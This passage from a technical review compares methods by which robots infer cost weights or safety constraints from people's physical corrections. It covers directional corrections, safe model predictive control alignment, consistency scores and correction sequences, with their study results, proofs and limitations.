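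The 17 people who tried both methods in simulated games succeeded more often with directional corrections and also needed less practice. In the robot arm game, participants failed an average of 0.82 early rounds with intended trajectories before they began to succeed consistently, and none with directional corrections. In the drone game, the difference was smaller (0.24 rounds against none) and not statistically significant.

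Jin and colleagues also had one newcomer, who had practised in simulation, teach a real drone to fly through a gate. The drone passed the gate on the wrong side, then flew too low, then stopped itself just before hitting a pillar. The newcomer had made a correction before that stop, and the drone flew through the gate on its fourth attempt. The trial did not compare their method with another.

### Cuts over a short horizon

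The plans in those games covered the whole task. Xie and colleagues applied the same kind of cut to model predictive control, with plans that covered two seconds in their simulated arm task. The correction changes only the first action of the current plan, which is the only one the robot carries out.

They also had the robot learn a safety constraint, described by θ, instead of the task's cost, which the designer supplies. To keep its plans inside the constraint, the robot adds a penalty of −γ ln(margin) to the cost, where the margin is the distance left before the limit. The penalty grows without bound as the margin approaches zero.

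Suppose a robot is reaching across a table towards a diner, who has a limit in mind for how far it should reach. Each metre of reach lowers the task's cost by 1, and γ is 0.1. The best plan then stops 0.1 metres short of the robot's estimate of the limit. If the estimate is 1 metre, the robot plans to reach 0.9 metres.

If the diner pushes the arm back, the robot concludes that the true limit is below 1 metre, because otherwise the push would not reduce the penalised cost. Xie and colleagues also assume that people intervene while the plan is still safe, so the limit must be above 0.9 metres. A single push therefore narrows the limit to a range of 10 centimetres. But if the true limit was 0.8 metres and the diner reacted late, the robot has permanently ruled out the correct value.

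Xie and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of corrections needed if the corrections satisfy these assumptions and the starting range contains the right weights. The limit can be very loose. In their drone game, the constraint had 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. Their formula would allow 342 corrections even if every point in the largest ball inside this range were acceptable, while participants averaged 15.7 in successful trials.

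The method can also detect when the right weights lie outside the starting range. If they do, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of that range as the number of corrections goes to infinity. In practice, after the maximum number of corrections, the robot checks whether its estimate is very close to the edge. A trial in the drone game failed if it took more than 25 corrections, so no trial could have reached this check. The proof also assumes that some set of weights is right, so it does not cover the case where a feature is missing.

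In a simulated pendulum task, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average over 50 runs, while a method that treated the correction as an exact measurement of the slope needed 240. Xie and colleagues adapted this comparison method from related work because they knew of no earlier method for learning safety constraints from corrections.

Fifteen people then taught robots in three tasks.

| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per success |
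|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flying through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm reaching through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water as it moves | 84.0% | 6.9 |

In the last task, participants pushed the arm itself, and a trial succeeded if more than 50 grams of water landed in a sink. The study didn't test any other method for comparison, so it shows that people can use this one but not that it is better than others. Xie and colleagues attribute most failures to wrong corrections.

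The learned constraints were accurate only where people had made corrections. In the drone game, all the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge, where people corrected it. The average learned constraint matched the top of the gate and missed the bottom. A drone using it would fail if someone gave it a target below the gate.

### Finding the cost term responsible

An engineer whose robot behaves badly may have dozens of cost terms to examine. In *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, Barron and Zhang (2025) score each term by whether that term alone would move the plan in the direction of a correction, and call a term *consistent* if its score is positive. The scores do not test whether any single cost could fit a whole set of corrections.

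For the downward push on the mug, the height term scores +4, and the terms for effort and for missing the shelf score −2 each. The scores sum to zero because the terms balance in an optimal plan. To move the plan in the direction of the push, the engineer can raise the weight on height or lower the other two weights.

Barron and Zhang proved for linear systems that after such an increase, some plan in the desired direction is better than the old one. They report that in practice the new best plan also lies in that direction, but they did not prove this. Unlike Jin and colleagues, they also allow corrections to states, so an engineer can ask for more speed without working out which controls would produce it.

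One of their simulations shows why the rest of the plan matters. A vehicle planning five seconds ahead slowed down because its sensors had wrongly reported an obstacle. The correction was a higher speed at step 10. The obstacle term had the lowest score. Its cost at step 10 was zero because the vehicle would not reach the obstacle for almost 40 more steps, so an analysis of the costs around step 10 would have missed the cause.

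In another simulation, the vehicle replanned at every step. For ten steps it wrongly predicted that the vehicle ahead would slow down, so it braked. The score for keeping a safe distance was negative throughout those steps, although that term's cost was below 0.001.

Barron and Zhang also use the scores to set the weights automatically. Their method penalises inconsistent terms but does not rule out any weights, so a wrong correction does less lasting damage than it would if the method ruled weights out. It can give the same term different weights at different points in the plan, as long as the weights never increase with time. When predictions about the vehicle ahead were right for only the first second, the learned weights on the terms that used them became small soon after that second. The error in following distance fell below 0.15 metres. A program generated the corrections in these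 tests from set requirements, so the results do not show how well the method handles people's mistakes.

### Reading several corrections together

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* takes in more of the interaction instead of less. Its method treats all the pushes so far as one connected attempt to correct the robot. Each push deforms the complete trajectory left by the previous push, which gives a series of full-horizon trajectories. For K pushes, the score of the series under θ is

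Σ α^(K−i) × (reward of trajectory i) − γ Σ ‖push i‖²

where i numbers the pushes, α makes earlier trajectories count for less, and γ is now the price of effort. Including the intermediate trajectories reflects the idea that people avoid causing serious harm on the way to a better result.

The probability of the series is the exponential of this score, divided by the exponential of the best score that K pushes could have achieved under θ. In the grocery-bag example, the person's first push squeezes the bag, and the second moves the other arm to restore the gap. If the person had wanted to squeeze the bag, a different second push could have scored much higher, so that objective becomes unlikely.

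Finding the best series of pushes means choosing both when and how to push, which takes too long to do while someone is holding the arm. The computer does this beforehand for a sample of values of θ. For each value, it tries random sets of times, optimises the pushes for each set, and stores the best score. During the task, it only has to score the pushes the person made.

The researchers compared this method with one that treats each push as independent and another that compares only the first and last trajectories, and so cannot learn until the task is over. In an online navigation task and an in-person task with a robot arm, people conveyed their objectives best when the robot considered the whole series of pushes. The method fixes the problem of isolated pushes, but it still needs a smoothing rule and so still relies on an intended trajectory.

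### The timing of a correction

The cut produced by a push depends on when the push happens. If the person had pushed the mug down during the second step instead of the first, the cut would have been θ₁ > 2θ₂ instead of θ₁ − θ₂ > 1. Weights of θ₁ = 1.5 and θ₂ = 0.6 satisfy θ₁ > 2θ₂ but not θ₁ − θ₂ > 1. Recording the push one step late could therefore remove the right weights. Xie and colleagues list such delays among the possible reasons for failures with the real arm.

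Their method also treats the decision to intervene as evidence, since it assumes that the plan is still safe at that moment. In simulation, they varied how close the pendulum got to its limit before a correction came, and compared their method with one based on earlier work in which people stop the robot. The comparison method treats an intervention as a sign that the limit is near, so it learned the wrong weights when corrections came early. The cuts remained accurate because they require only that the correction come before the limit. The simulated person never corrected too late, so the test doesn't show how much harm late corrections do.

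There is some evidence that people do intervene early. Jin and colleagues observed that participants could usually predict a collision and correct the robot before its emergency stop. But people differ in how cautious they are, and someone who is nervous around robots may intervene when nothing is wrong.

These methods update θ only after a correction. If a person goes a minute without touching the robot, the motion may be acceptable, the person may have stopped paying attention, or a correction may not be worth the effort. Learning from the absence of a correction would require a model of when people choose to intervene, as well as how.

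### What each method gives up

| Method | Evidence | Motion included | What stands in for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery matrix | Segment of a demonstration | The segment | One unknown for each state variable |
| Directional corrections | Direction and time of a push | Full plan | Nothing needed within the plan |
| Safe MPC alignment | Direction and time of a push | Short plan, such as two seconds | Terminal cost set by the designer |
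| Consistency scores | Desired change in controls or states | Full plan, five seconds in tests | Nothing needed within the plan |
| Correction sequences | All pushes so far | Full deformed trajectories | Smoothing rule |

All of these methods need a list of features or cost terms, as well as a model of the dynamics. The sequence method uses the model mainly for planning. The other four also use its derivatives to work out how a change in one control affects later states, so errors in the model can lead directly to wrong weights.

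Only the recovery matrix and safe MPC alignment leave out the distant future. The recovery matrix estimates how much the unseen part of the task matters, but it doesn't show why. Safe MPC alignment instead relies on a terminal cost that the designer chose before the person touched the robot. If someone pushes the robot's arm aside because of a laptop three seconds ahead, but the robot plans only two seconds ahead, it may attribute the push to something closer.
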